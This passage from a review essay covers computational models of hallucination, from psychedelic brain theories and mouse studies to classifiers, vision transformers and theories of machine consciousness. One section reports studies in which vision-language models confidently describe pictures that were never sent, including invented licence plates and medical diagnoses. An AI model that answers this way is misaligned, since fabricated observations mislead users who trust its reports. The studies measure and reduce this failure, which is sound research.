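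REBUS might also be right about some beliefs but wrong about vision. In *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, 11 healthy people became less confident in negative beliefs about themselves after 25 mg of psilocybin. This fits the theory, but a belief such as "I am a failure" is very different from an expectation about the shape of a digit. The drug could weaken negative self-beliefs while strengthening the influence of visual expectations.

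### What happens in the visual cortex of mice

Experiments on animals can measure activity more directly. *Visual Hallucinations in Serotonergic Psychedelics and Lewy Body Diseases* describes how Azimi and colleagues used light to activate serotonin 2A signalling in the primary visual cortex of mice. This weakened responses to visual stimuli but not spontaneous activity. The result fits the oneirogen hypothesis, in which the drug reduces bottom-up input. It does not rule out REBUS, because a weaker signal can still have more influence if the expectations opposing it have weakened even more.

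In *Psychedelic 5-HT2A agonist increases spontaneous and evoked 5-Hz oscillations*, White, Azimi and colleagues (2026) used voltage-sensitive fluorescent proteins to record from neurons across the upper surface of the cortex in five awake mice, before and after injecting them with one of two drugs that activate the 2A receptor. Before the injection, the primary visual cortex had short bursts of activity at about five cycles per second, both spontaneously and after the mice saw moving stripes. After the injection, the median rate of spontaneous bursts doubled from 0.025 to 0.05 per second, and the median length of bursts following the stripes increased from 0.70 to 1.07 seconds.

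Similar bursts also became more common in the retrosplenial cortex, an area that helps connect vision with memory. Burst strength in the two areas was correlated only after the injection. White and colleagues interpret these changes as stronger top-down control of perception. In Neuroscience News' *Psychedelics Shift Brain Networks, Sparking Memory-Driven Perception* (2026), the team's leader, Dirk Jancke, describes the resulting state as "a bit like partial dreaming".

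The recordings support this interpretation only weakly. Activity in the visual cortex came about 18 milliseconds before activity in the retrosplenial cortex, with and without the drug, and the stripes rarely caused bursts in the retrosplenial cortex alone. White and colleagues infer that the visual cortex triggers the retrosplenial bursts, which is a bottom-up effect. They did not silence either area or test whether the mice were remembering anything. The evidence that visual responses weaken comes from the team's earlier studies.

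Together, the mouse experiments slightly favour the oneirogen hypothesis. They support its claim that psychedelics weaken the response to visual input, but they do not show that higher areas gain influence over the visual cortex.

Another mouse experiment favours REBUS, but for the period after the drug has worn off. West, Imai and colleagues (2026), in *Psychedelics relax predictive processing in the post-acute period*, tested 12 mice one day after giving them psilocybin and seven one day after giving them salt water. The mice saw stripes whose angle changed at a predictable point in each sequence. The visual cortex responded strongly to this expected change in the psilocybin group, but less in the control group. Recordings also suggested that, after psilocybin, the anterior cingulate area, a higher region that helps to predict visual input, had less influence on the visual cortex.

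West and colleagues found a related effect in humans. Sixteen people who had taken psilocybin or LSD in the previous three weeks made very fast eye movements to a predictable target in 4.3% of trials, compared with 10.5% for 16 people who had not. The researchers did not assign anyone to take a drug, so the groups may have differed in other ways, but the mouse experiment makes this less of a concern.

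Psychedelics could strengthen top-down influence during the experience and still weaken it afterwards. West and colleagues found that psilocybin caused growth in the connections of cingulate neurons that project to the visual cortex. They suggest that this growth was unselective and made the cingulate's signals less precise. In the wake-sleep network, hallucinatory activity likewise changes the weights in directions that ordinary learning would not. Researchers could let the network learn at a high α, return α to zero, and test whether its top-down predictions have become worse.

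### Is the model about serotonin at all?

One of the paper's reviewers was not convinced that the model applies specifically to drugs that act on the serotonin 2A receptor. Ketamine, which blocks NMDA glutamate receptors, and salvinorin A, which activates kappa-opioid receptors, also cause hallucinations. People describe salvinorin A as especially dream-like, perhaps more so than LSD or psilocybin, and the visual effects of these drugs differ considerably. eLife's editors called the simulations convincing but agreed that the link to 2A drugs was unclear.

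Bredenberg and colleagues reply that several mechanisms could raise α, including ketamine, kappa-opioid drugs and perhaps genetic conditions. They chose the 2A receptor because its effects are comparatively simple and well studied. This reply largely accepts the objection, because nothing in the network represents serotonin and α would have the same effect whatever raised it. The connection to psychedelics depends entirely on where 2A receptors are and what they do to dendrites.

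Recordings from rats suggest that drugs acting on different receptors can produce a similar brain state. In *5-HT2AR and NMDAR psychedelics induce similar hyper-synchronous states*, 5-HT2A drugs and NMDA blockers both strongly increased rapid oscillations at around 150 cycles per second, while amphetamine did not. This makes a shared mechanism more plausible. But the 2A drugs mostly inhibited interneurons, whereas the NMDA blockers excited them. The inhibition by 2A drugs fits poorly with the proposed mapping, in which psychedelics excite at least one type of interneuron.

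The reviewer also asked about lisuride, which activates the 2A receptor but rarely causes hallucinations at medical doses. Bredenberg and colleagues point out that lisuride binds much more strongly than LSD to the serotonin 1A receptor, which suppresses spontaneous activity in the cortex. They add that the receptors responsible for hallucinations may be inside the cell, where only some drugs can reach them. This could also explain why serotonin itself does not cause hallucinations. Both explanations are reasonable, but the model does not include 1A receptors or cell membranes. Silencing apical dendrites in animals given LSD, lisuride, ketamine or salvinorin A would show which of these drugs increase top-down influence.

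## Recognition networks and transformers that produce content from noise or a missing image

Researchers built or adapted the models described so far to imitate hallucination, but networks built for other purposes can produce similar content. An object classifier produces edges and patterns that are not in its input when a program reuses the classifier's training signals to change its activity. A transformer, a network in which each part of the input can affect how every other part is processed, responds to random noise with activity linked to real objects. Chatbots that accept images can describe an image when the user has not sent one.

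### Reusing a classifier's training signals

Toosi and Miller (2024), in *Generative perceptual inference in deep neural network models of object recognition*, started with ResNet50, a feedforward classifier trained to sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Their method keeps the weights fixed, as DeepDream does, and uses the error signals of backpropagation to change the activity of an early layer. They now call this generative inference.

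Let x_t be the layer's activity after *t* updates, starting from its response x_0 to the real picture, and let E be an error that the researchers choose. In simplified form, each update is

x_(t+1) = x_t + η × g_t ÷ ‖g_t‖

Here g_t is the gradient of E, ‖g_t‖ is its overall size, and η sets the size of the step. The program then cuts back any change from x_0 that exceeds a limit ε, so a smaller ε keeps the activity closer to the real picture.

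One choice of E, "increase confidence", uses the category *c* that the network considered least likely at first. E is −ln p_c, so raising it makes *c* even less likely. If z_j is the network's score for category *j* and p_j its probability, the gradient works out as

g = Σ_j p_j ∇z_j − ∇z_c

The update therefore weakens the evidence for *c* and strengthens the evidence for every category in proportion to its current probability. When *c* is an absurd answer, the update moves the activity towards whatever the picture already slightly resembles, much as DeepDream does.

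The other main choice, Prior-Guided Drift Diffusion, uses no categories. Toosi's *Generative Inference Demo* describes it as moving away from a noisy version of the input. The program compares the network's response to the current activity with its response to a noisy copy, then increases the difference. The gradient calculation filters this random difference through the features the network is sensitive to, so edges and parts of objects can grow while most of the noise disappears.

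### Why robust training leaves an image prior

The method depends on how the classifier was trained. In 2019, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues showed in *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* that a single classifier could generate and edit pictures if it was adversarially robust. In adversarial training, a program finds the small change to each picture that most increases the classifier's error, and the classifier learns from the altered picture. "Robust" means resistant to these worst-case changes, not just to random noise.

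Suppose a classifier separates two categories using an obvious shape and a faint texture. The shape measures +1 on average in one category and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The texture averages only +0.1 or −0.1, but its standard deviation is 0.05, so it is more reliable. If both follow a bell curve, the best weight for each feature is twice its average divided by its variance:

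| | Shape | Texture |
|---|---|---|
| Weight after ordinary training | 2 | 80 |
| Weight when an adversary can shift each feature by 0.2 | 1.6 | 0 |

A step along the ordinary classifier's gradient changes the texture 40 times as much as the shape, so the picture barely looks different. The texture is useless to the robust classifier because the adversary can reverse it completely. A step along the robust classifier's gradient therefore changes only the shape, and a person would notice the result.

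Toosi and Miller make a stronger claim. Let x be a picture and y its category. Bayes' rule gives

∇ ln p(x | y) = ∇ ln p(y | x) + ∇ ln p(x)

The left side is the direction in which a picture becomes a more probable example of its category. A classifier supplies only the first term on the right, but Toosi and Miller (2024) report in *Illusions as features* that the error signals in a robust network approximate the left side. This can't be true of classifiers in general, because anything that all the categories share drops out of the classifier's term. If every photograph were lit from above, a classifier could tell the categories apart without learning that, but a full model of photographs would need to include it.

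Their 2025 preprint, *Generative inference unifies feedback processing for learning and perception*, states more cautiously that, under certain assumptions, the gradients approximate directions informative about the data distribution. A robust classifier therefore has a partial prior. It has learned which visible features distinguish kinds of objects, but not necessarily how common each kind of picture is.

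The search procedure can also supply part of the prior. *Direct Ascent Synthesis* (2025) reports high-quality pictures from CLIP models, which learn to match photographs with captions and have no generative training. The method searched for pictures that suited three such models at once, relying on both constraints on the search and what the models had learned.

### An illusory square, a vase and patterns from noise

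A Kanizsa square is made of four black discs, each missing a quarter, and people who look at it see a white square with edges running across blank paper. According to Toosi (2025), ResNet50, which had never been trained on such figures, first classified one as a plectrum with low confidence and ranked "trolleybus" as the least likely category. As the program moved the network's activity away from "trolleybus", contours gradually appeared around the square, and the classification changed to "lampshade" with higher confidence.

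The contours match what people see better than the label does. The network had no category for squares, so the procedure made the figure more like the nearest object it had learned. Three other feedforward networks trained on the same photographs also developed contours, but networks of the same designs trained on faces or places did not. *Unifying Gestalt Principles Through Inference-Time Prior Integration* reports the same dependence on training data. These results make it unlikely that the update rule alone produces the squares.

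Rubin's vase can be seen as a vase or as two faces in profile. Given this figure, the object-trained network developed vase-like patterns, and a network of the same design trained on faces developed facial features. The experiment doesn't reproduce the way a person, who knows both objects and faces, alternates between the two views.

Toosi then started from the same noise with both choices of E. Each produced what she describes as meaningful patterns, but the patterns differed, so the content depended on the goal the researchers chose as well as on what the network had learned. Toosi compares these patterns to imagination and hallucination, but there is less evidence for them than for the illusions. Researchers can check whether the edges of a Kanizsa square appear in the right place, but noise has no right place for a pattern to appear, so a fair test would ask people who don't know the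 network's training data to identify the patterns.

One procedure produces both illusions and hallucination-like content. Toosi and Miller, in *Generative Inference*, arrange the results along a scale from pure sensory evidence to pure prior knowledge. With a clear photograph, the network needs no updates. With a Kanizsa figure, the updates add edges to a stimulus that is present, so the result is an illusion. With noise, the result is hallucination-like because there is no object for it to match. The network and the update rule stay the same, but the other settings may not. The demonstration loads separate "optimal" parameters for each illusion, which makes the results less impressive than if one setting had produced them all.

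Toosi presents another demonstration, *Human Hallucination Prediction*, as a forecast of what people will hallucinate in ambiguous pictures. However, seeing a face in such a picture is usually an illusion rather than a hallucination. To test the forecast, researchers would need to collect people's descriptions before running the network.

Toosi and Miller present the method as a model of feedback in the brain. In animals, neurons in early visual areas respond to illusory contours after a delay, and in mice this response depends on feedback from higher areas. But the model's "feedback" is a gradient calculation, which raises the same doubts as it does in DeepDream, and Toosi and Miller acknowledge that the model is not dynamical. Feedback connections alone were not enough to produce the effects. Toosi tested two recurrent networks trained to recognise objects, CORnet-S and a predictive coding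 network, and concluded that such training does not automatically produce the signs of prior knowledge seen in the brain.

Kobayashi and Nishida (2026), in *Visualizing Illusory Contours Perceived by Deep Neural Networks*, looked for illusory shapes without updating the network's activity towards a new goal. They searched for a picture that evokes the same internal activity as the illusion, while restricting the pixels in the areas that induce it. Illusory shapes appeared in pictures recovered from the early layers of several trained networks, but not with untrained networks or control figures. This suggests that a single bottom-up pass already contains something related to the illusory shape. Alternatively, the early layers may barely distinguish a real surface from its absence, in which case the search could add a surface to the picture without changing that activity much.

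### A feedback pathway that learns to draw

Before generative inference, in 2023, Toosi and Issa, in *Brain-like Flexible Visual Inference by Harnessing Feedback-Feedforward Alignment*, trained a network with a separate pathway for feedback. The forward pathway F turns a picture into a category, and the feedback pathway B turns the category scores back into a picture. Each pathway carries the other's error signals during training. In a small network with one hidden layer, the changes to the hidden connections are

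change in lower weights of F = rate × (upper weights of B × category error) × picture

change in upper weights of B = rate × (lower weights of F × picture error) × category scores

Ordinary backpropagation needs the exact forward weights to carry errors down, and it is hard to see how the brain could copy them. In the new method, the two pathways gradually align because each has to be useful to the other. On the MNIST handwritten digits, the network classified slightly less accurately than one trained by backpropagation, and it reconstructed digits well from only ten category scores. It did worse on small colour photographs, so Toosi and Issa used digits for the remaining experiments.

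To produce a hallucination, they started with random noise and ran the two pathways in a loop:

new picture = old picture + h × (B(F(old picture)) − old picture) + fresh noise

The number *h* starts small and rises towards 1. (The paper's listing subtracts the other way round, presumably by mistake, since this would push the picture away from its reconstruction.) The justification comes from a theorem about removing noise. If someone adds bell-curve noise of variance σ² to a picture, then

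best estimate of the clean picture − noisy picture = σ² × ∇ ln p(noisy picture)

Suppose a pixel's brightness averages 0.5 with a variance of 0.01, the noise has a variance of 0.03, and the noisy pixel measures 0.9. The best estimate of its true brightness is 0.5 + (0.01 ÷ 0.04) × 0.4 = 0.6, a change of −0.3. The gradient is −0.4 ÷ 0.04 = −10, and multiplying it by the noise variance, 0.03, also gives −0.3. The changes made by any network that removes noise optimally therefore point toward more probable pictures. Toosi and Issa had not trained their network to remove noise, but they assumed the theorem would still be a useful guide because the network had turned out to be robust to noise.

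Recognisable digits emerged, and they looked better when the researchers added more noise at each step. In the high-noise runs, a step that closed a tenth of the gap to the reconstruction added noise about 39% as large as the gap, compared with about 4% in the low-noise runs. Toosi and Issa suggest that spontaneous activity in the visual cortex might refine hallucinations in a similar way. But the high-noise runs typically took about twice as many steps, so the digits may have looked better because they had longer to develop. The researchers also judged the digits mainly by eye.

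The same loop filled in digits partly hidden by a black square. To imitate voluntary imagery, Toosi and Issa added the average top-layer activity for a chosen digit, such as a 5, on every cycle. In this model, imagery differs from hallucination because a top-down signal specifies its content.

The term "feedback-driven" fits this network better than it fits the classifiers, because a learned top-down pathway generates the digits. But the pathway affects the upper layers only by changing the input image, and Toosi and Issa do not describe the network as explicitly recurrent.

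### Pure noise in a vision transformer

Generative inference requires a program to change the network's activity many times. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) studied how a transformer responds to noise in a single pass. They showed 1.3 million noise images, with every pixel drawn at random, to a CLIP model trained on 1.4 billion image-caption pairs.

Each layer describes a patch of the picture with 768 numbers, which are hard to interpret directly. For each layer, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites such a list as a combination of a few "concepts" out of a possible 49,152:

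activity ≈ Σ_i f_i d_i + b

Here d_i is the activity pattern for concept *i*, f_i is how strongly that concept is present, and b is a constant. Training penalises both the error of this approximation and the sum of the f_i, so most f_i stay at zero.

The autoencoders learned only from responses to noise. To find out what their concepts meant, Suresh and colleagues ran 50,000 ordinary photographs through the transformer and took the 16 that activated each concept most. They counted a concept as interpretable if the labels of those photographs had an average similarity in meaning above 0.75 out of 1. A large share of the concepts passed. They then added a concept's pattern to the transformer's activity while it processed unrelated photographs. They called the concept steerable if the transformer's labels for all 32 photographs in a batch changed to the concept's label. Fewer concepts passed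 this test, mostly in the early and middle layers.

A feedforward network can detect a category in noise because its weights already contain what it learned from real pictures. If 1,000 category detectors give a noise picture scores that follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 3.2 by chance. When the network converts the scores to probabilities, the top category gets about 1.5%, or about 15 times the average. One category will score highest even in noise, and each layer passes such accidental matches on to the next.

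This is not yet equivalent to seeing a dog in the noise. The concepts were named using photographs, and the same pattern may be much weaker in the response to noise than in the response to a photograph of a dog. If training had arranged the transformer's whole activity space around real objects, almost any direction in it might look meaningful. Comparing the concepts with randomly chosen directions would help rule this out.

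Suresh and colleagues also cut photographs into patches and shuffled them, this time using autoencoders trained on ordinary photographs. With the smallest patches, an average of 38 more concepts were active in the sixth layer than with intact photographs. Shuffling single words had a similar effect in a language model, with 81 extra concepts in the ninth layer. The researchers conclude that transformers impose more structure as the input becomes less structured. Some of the increase may occur because the autoencoders need more concepts to describe unfamiliar activity.

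### Descriptions of pictures that nobody sent

Vision-language models produce this content as words. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions about pictures, ten in each of 20 categories, and sent them without any pictures to leading models of 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. On average, each model answered confidently more than 60% of the time. When the researchers added a commonly used instruction to base statements on the visual evidence, most models answered confidently 90% to 100% of the time.

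The answers were often very specific. Gemini 3 Pro reported a Texas licence plate, "BYR 3342", and counted 98 people in a crowd. GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle when asked to identify the tissue on a microscope slide.

GPT-5 also judged the answers, counting each one as a "mirage" unless it mentioned a missing picture or expressed uncertainty. A confident answer would count even if it described nothing visual, so the rate measures failure to detect the missing picture better than it measures invented detail.

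*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (2026) used a stricter judge, which compared each answer with a caption of the picture the model had received. The study checked this judge against 420 human labels. It tested ten models on blank pictures and on real pictures other than the ones the questions were about. Before extra training, the models gave mirage answers in 45% to 88% of cases.

A vision-language model usually combines an image encoder, which turns a picture into lists of numbers, with a language model that uses those lists and the question to predict the next word. Without a picture, the language model can still predict words from the question. Suppose 95% of training questions asking for a licence plate are followed by a plate number and 5% by a remark that the picture is missing. A model that relied on the wording alone would give a number 95% of the time. Each word it produces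 becomes part of the input for the next, so an answer that begins "Based on the image" tends to continue as a description.

Asadi and colleagues found that the wording of a question can reveal much about its answer. They trained a small language model, which could not process images, on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays. On new questions from the same collection, it beat the leading vision-language models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Its explanations resembled those written for real X-rays.

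Four models also answered questions from six standard tests with and without the pictures. Their accuracy without pictures was on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy with them. For example, GPT-5.1 answered 43.8% of questions correctly on a microscopy test without pictures and 61.5% with them, a ratio of 71%. These ratios include lucky guesses. Choosing at random among five answers would be right 20% of the time, which is already 33% of GPT-5.1's accuracy with pictures.

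GPT-5.1 usually did worse when the researchers told it that the picture was missing and asked it to guess. Asadi and colleagues suggest that the model works differently when it proceeds as if a picture were present, but they acknowledge that they did not identify the mechanism. The instruction to guess may also have made the model reason less carefully.

### A false report is not an inner picture

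The X-ray experiment suggests that a model can write a detailed description without first forming something like an image, because a network with no visual pathway wrote similar descriptions.

Another experiment by Asadi and colleagues suggests that the details arise as the model writes. They asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose each of five kinds of medical image, changing only the random seed, the number that determines how the model chooses among probable words. The prompt said an image was attached, but none was. The diagnoses varied widely, and diseases were more common overall than normal results. Because the input is the same in every run, the model's internal state before the first word should be essentially the same too. That state contains a range of possible descriptions, and the random choice of words settles on one, such as a particular tumour in one run and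 a healthy lung in another.

The Boltzmann machine's units settle into one particular digit before anyone decodes their state. To show something similar in a vision-language model, researchers would have to recover specific visual details from its internal state before the model put them into words.

*Mirage Probes* (2026) compares each model's answers with and without the picture, labels the answers that seem not to depend on it, and tests whether the model's internal activity predicts the label. A successful prediction would show that the model processes such questions differently, but not that its activity resembles an image.

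*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* also suggests that mirages arise on the language side. Training only small components added to the language model reduced mirage rates to between 3% and 18%. Mirages on blank pictures disappeared, and the rest came from real pictures of the right kind that did not belong to the question. The trained models also sometimes declined to answer when given the right picture. If the image encoder had been producing false pictures, this training would have left them in place and changed only how the language model used them.

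### The chatbot sense of "hallucination"

When people say a chatbot hallucinates, they usually mean it states something false, for example by citing an article that does not exist. Barros (2025), in *I Think, Therefore I Hallucinate*, argues that such errors and human hallucinations both come from prediction under uncertainty, but also notes that a language model works from patterns in text, whereas human perception draws on several senses. A chatbot can state something false without perceiving anything, and an invented reference is closer to confabulation, in which people with certain memory disorders fill gaps with plausible stories they do not know are false.

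Asadi and colleagues also separate mirages from this usual meaning. They say a chatbot hallucinates when it adds unsupported details to a genuine task, such as an extra object in a picture it received. In a mirage, it proceeds as if it had received a picture that does not exist. Its answer may still be correct, as many answers to the test questions were, so correctness does not distinguish a mirage from a hallucination. Neither term implies an image-like state.

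*From Noise to Narrative* also uses "hallucination" for false statements, in a separate experiment with the language model Gemma. Suresh and colleagues had Gemma summarise 1,006 articles, and a scoring program rated how far each summary departed from its source. The concepts active while Gemma processed an article explained about 27% of the variation in these scores. Suppressing ten of those concepts lowered the average score of the worst quarter of summaries from 0.91 to 0.72, where 1 is the worst possible. Some of the improvement could be regression to the mean, since summaries chosen for extreme scores would tend to improve after almost any change.

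This experiment links internal concepts to unfaithful summaries, but Gemma processed ordinary articles, not noise. The experiment does not show that the object-like concepts evoked by noise in the vision transformer lead to false statements, or that a chatbot's false statements begin with anything like a visual hallucination.

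## Which models have the features that theories of consciousness look for

Image-like content can arise in a network in so many ways that it is weak evidence of anything resembling visual experience. Theories of consciousness tie experience to more specific features, such as signals that return from higher visual areas to lower ones, or a mechanism that sorts perception from imagination. The models differ widely in which of these features they have:

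| Model | Top-down signals during its own inference? | Input | Who reads out the image? | Does anything check the source? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann machine (Reichert and colleagues) | Yes, at every step | Blank, noise or one fixed picture | Researchers, with a separate decoder | No |
| Cortical sheet (Ermentrout and Cowan) | No, only lateral signals | None | Researchers, by mapping the cortex onto the visual field | No |
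| DeepDream | No | Photograph or noise | Nobody; the output is a picture | No |
| Classifier with generator (Suzuki and colleagues) | No | Photograph | Nobody; the output is a picture | Only during the generator's training |
| StyleGAN (Schartner and Timmermann) | Signals only go down; it interprets nothing | Random numbers | Nobody; the output is a picture | Only during training |
| Wake-sleep network (Bredenberg and colleagues) | Only when α is above 0 | Digit, photograph or black image | Researchers, from the lowest layer | No |
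| Large autoencoders (Bredenberg and colleagues) | Yes, in one downward pass | Photograph or black image | The network's own downward pass | No |
| Generative inference (Toosi and Miller) | No, an outside program changes the activity | Illusion figure or noise | Researchers, from an early layer | No |
| Two-pathway network (Toosi and Issa) | Only by redrawing the input | Noise | The network's feedback pathway | No |
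| Vision transformer (Suresh and colleagues) | No | Noise | Researchers, with sparse autoencoders | No |
| Vision-language models (Asadi and colleagues) | No, though each word affects the next | Question without its picture | Nobody; the output is text | Rarely, unless trained to decline |

All the models differ from people in how the hallucinated image is read out. Someone with Charles Bonnet syndrome who hallucinates a cat can describe it, reach for it or decide to ignore it, so many parts of the brain must have access to the image. The Boltzmann machine's decoder sends nothing back to the running network, and DeepDream's pictures are viewed only by people.

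Global workspace theory holds that information becomes conscious when a workspace with limited capacity selects it and broadcasts it to many specialised systems, such as those for speech, memory and planning. The image models have no such systems. Vision-language models come closer because they join an image encoder to a language model, and some researchers have suggested that the stream of information a transformer passes from layer to layer could serve as a workspace. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) finds this case weak because the stream is not a clear bottleneck and nothing broadcasts its contents back to the separate parts of the model.

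### Signals that return to lower areas

The neuroscientist Victor Lamme developed recurrent processing theory to explain why people consciously see some stimuli and process others without seeing them. When light reaches the eye, signals first sweep from lower to higher visual areas. This sweep can detect features and categorise objects, but in Lamme's view it produces no experience. If the stimulus is strong enough, higher areas then send signals back to lower ones, and this exchange organises the features into a scene in which objects stand out from a background. Lamme considers the exchange enough for visual experience, even without attention or a contribution from the prefrontal cortex.

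In *Beyond the Feedforward Model*, Koenig and He review experiments that support the theory. In one, a magnetic pulse to V5, a motion-sensitive area, made people see flashes. A second pulse, to the primary visual cortex (V1) 5 to 45 milliseconds later, disrupted the flashes, presumably by interfering with signals returning from V5. This result is especially relevant to hallucination because no visual stimulus caused the flashes. In another experiment, pulses to early visual cortex disrupted the illusory edges of a Kanizsa figure when delivered 100 to 135 milliseconds after the figure appeared, but had little effect at 80 to 100 milliseconds.

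The timing is good evidence that early visual areas have to do something after the first sweep. But the returning signals could either be part of the experience or only help produce it, because early areas also send what they receive back up to higher areas.

The Boltzmann machine meets Lamme's condition most clearly. Its layers exchange signals in both directions throughout a hallucination, and the hallucination depends on this exchange, since the images stopped when Reichert and colleagues silenced the first hidden layer of an adapted network. But the network produces much less of the organised scene that the exchange is supposed to create, because its images have no background for an object to stand out from.

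Feedback connections alone cannot be enough, since they are just as strong while the network is silent. Lamme's theory distinguishes conscious from unconscious states of the same visual system, so it matters whether the feedback is carrying the content of an image at a given moment.

The wake-sleep network has a loop only at the intermediate values of α that represent the drugged state. Taken literally, the theory would therefore make the network a better candidate for experience when it is on psychedelics than when it is awake or dreaming, although people have experiences in all three states. This mismatch probably arises because the model simplifies the waking phase. The large autoencoders avoid the problem by using top-down signals in ordinary recognition, but their signals make only one pass up and one pass down.

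DeepDream, Suzuki and colleagues' classifier and generator, and generative inference do not meet the condition, because an outside program makes all the changes. Toosi and Issa's network does not meet it either, because its feedback pathway ends at the picture.

### Indicators and how much they count

Patrick Butlin, Robert Long and colleagues turned conditions like Lamme's into a checklist for AI systems. Their 2023 report derived 14 computational indicators from several theories, according to *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026). They concluded that no AI system of the time was conscious, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that satisfied the indicators. In *Identifying indicators of consciousness in AI systems* (2025), they set out the method more formally, as a way to adjust one's confidence that a particular system is conscious.

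Finding an indicator therefore raises the probability that a model is conscious, by an amount that depends on other judgements. Suppose someone gives a 50% chance to computational functionalism, the view that the right computations are enough for consciousness, and a 20% chance to recurrent processing theory if functionalism is true. They also think there is a 10% chance that a network as small as the Boltzmann machine has the right kind of recurrence. The combined probability is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.01, or 1%. Studying the network's connections can change only the 10%. Even that figure is hard to estimate, because the evidence for the theory comes from people, whose visual areas belong to a complete living brain, and nobody knows how much of the rest of that brain a system could lack and still be conscious.

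The first indicator is algorithmic recurrence, in which a network repeatedly applies the same operations to its own results. In a brain, the same physical neurons do this each time. Butlin and colleagues also accept an unrolled network whose layers share weights, since computers normally simulate networks without giving each unit its own hardware.

This indicator is looser than Lamme's condition. Ermentrout and Cowan's cortical sheet has the indicator because each neuron's activity returns to that neuron through its neighbours, even though no higher area sends anything down. Whether a network has the indicator can also depend only on whether its layers share weights. Van Bergen and Kriegeskorte describe work on residual networks, the family of feedforward networks that includes Toosi and Miller's ResNet50. These networks become equivalent to recurrent ones if certain layers have identical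 weights, and networks trained under this restriction recognised images about as well as those without it. ResNet50's layers have different weights, so it lacks the indicator, but a version with shared weights would have it and could perform about as well. It is hard to see why sharing weights alone would bring a network closer to experience.

*Agentic Large Language Models* notes that a transformer's forward pass is not recurrent either, so the vision transformer that found concepts in noise also lacks the indicator.

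Another indicator, "generative, top-down or noisy perception modules", seems to describe the hallucinating networks. The Boltzmann machine meets all three criteria because it generates images, uses feedback and switches its units at random. The wake-sleep network also qualifies. DeepDream's classifier does not, because it processes a given picture from the bottom up and responds the same way every time.

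This match is less significant than it looks. Internally generated activity is one of four indicators that Butlin and colleagues derive from higher-order theories, which hold that an experience requires the brain to represent its own perceptual state as well as the world. The others are a monitor that distinguishes reliable perception from noise, a system of beliefs and actions that relies on the monitor's output, and a code that represents similar qualities in similar ways while using few active units. Internally generated activity is on the list because the monitor has to tell it apart from reliable perception. A network that generates images but has no monitor cannot make this distinction, which these theories treat as essential.

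The Boltzmann machine only partly meets the indicator for sparse and smooth coding. The 2013 version is sparse because few units are active at once, but each unit is either on or off, so the network can represent gradual differences only through a unit's average activity over time or through groups of units. The network has no beliefs and takes no actions.

Predictive coding is also an indicator, but neither the Boltzmann machine nor the wake-sleep network fully qualifies. The Boltzmann machine's units send their states upward, rather than the errors in predictions from above. The wake-sleep network uses prediction errors to change its weights, but not to drive its activity.

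### Telling perception from imagination

Activity in the visual cortex can come from the world, from imagination or from random firing. In his version of higher-order theory, called perceptual reality monitoring, Hakwan Lau proposes that an automatic mechanism assesses this activity, and that a perceptual state becomes conscious when the mechanism accepts it as reliable.

The monitor's classification can differ from what the person believes. A patient with Charles Bonnet syndrome may see a cat while knowing that it is not there. On Lau's account, this happens because the monitor classifies the image as reliable even though the patient has concluded that the cat isn't real. Psychedelic imagery is harder to explain, because people describe it as vivid even though it often looks nothing like the real world. The account can explain this only if the monitor can classify an image as a strong, reliable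 signal without also classifying it as a plausible scene.

Gershman (2019), in *The Generative Adversarial Brain*, describes how a brain might acquire such a monitor. He begins with the puzzle that people have the impression of seeing the pattern of bathroom wallpaper clearly at the edge of their vision, where their eyesight is poor. They are also confident that the pattern continues behind their heads, but they don't see it there. The strength of a belief therefore doesn't determine whether it feels like sight. Similarly, the lamppost formula gives the best estimate of a distance but doesn't indicate whether the walker sees a lamppost or merely expects one.

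Gershman suggests that two systems in the brain compete. A generator produces simulated sensory states, and a discriminator learns to tell them from real ones. People experience whatever the discriminator endorses as real. If real input produces a certain state with probability r, the generator produces it with probability g, and the discriminator receives both sources equally often, the best possible verdict is

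probability that the state is real = r ÷ (r + g)

A state that is three times as common in real input as in generated input gets 3 ÷ 4 = 0.75. As the generator improves, each state's frequency in generated input (g) approaches its frequency in real input (r), and the discriminator's output approaches 0.5, which is no better than guessing. This is a problem for the proposal, because if a brain learned to imagine perfectly, its discriminator could no longer tell real input from generated input. The discriminator would need evidence beyond the content of the image, such as how the image changes when the eyes move. Gershman allows for this, and he calls his discussion of psychology and neuroscience "rampantly speculative".

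The generator that Suzuki and colleagues used and StyleGAN both learned by competing with a discriminator, a network trained to distinguish their pictures from photographs. The hallucination simulations use only the generators. Restoring the discriminators would not be enough to satisfy Lau's theory, because nothing in these systems would use the discriminators' output to form beliefs or guide action.

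### A threshold for reality

Experiments on people suggest that the brain's monitor relies partly on the strength of the signal. In an old experiment that Gershman describes, Perky asked participants to describe objects while showing them dim pictures of those objects, and the participants mistook the pictures for their own imagination. In *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, Dijkstra and Fleming (2023) gave each participant only one trial, because people quickly learn that some of the stimuli are real, and found that the brain mixes imagined and perceived signals.

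Dijkstra's team looked for this mixture with functional MRI in 2025. According to Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality*, participants looked at a screen of visual static while imagining stripes that sloped left or right. Half the time, the screen also showed faint stripes. People were more likely to report stripes when they were imagining the same pattern, even when the screen showed none. Activity in the fusiform gyrus, a visual area near the temples, predicted whether they judged the stripes to be real, including when they had only imagined them. The researchers think this activity adds imagery to perception, and that the anterior insula, another brain area, compares the total with a threshold.

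A simple calculation shows how such a threshold could fail. Let imagined stripes add 0.5 to the signal and faint real ones add 1.5, with bell-curve noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The person reports stripes whenever the total is above the threshold:

| Source of the signal | Average total | Reports with a threshold of 2 | Reports with a threshold of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise only | 0 | 2% | 16% |
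| Imagined stripes | 0.5 | 7% | 31% |
| Real stripes | 1.5 | 31% | 69% |
| Real and imagined stripes | 2 | 50% | 84% |

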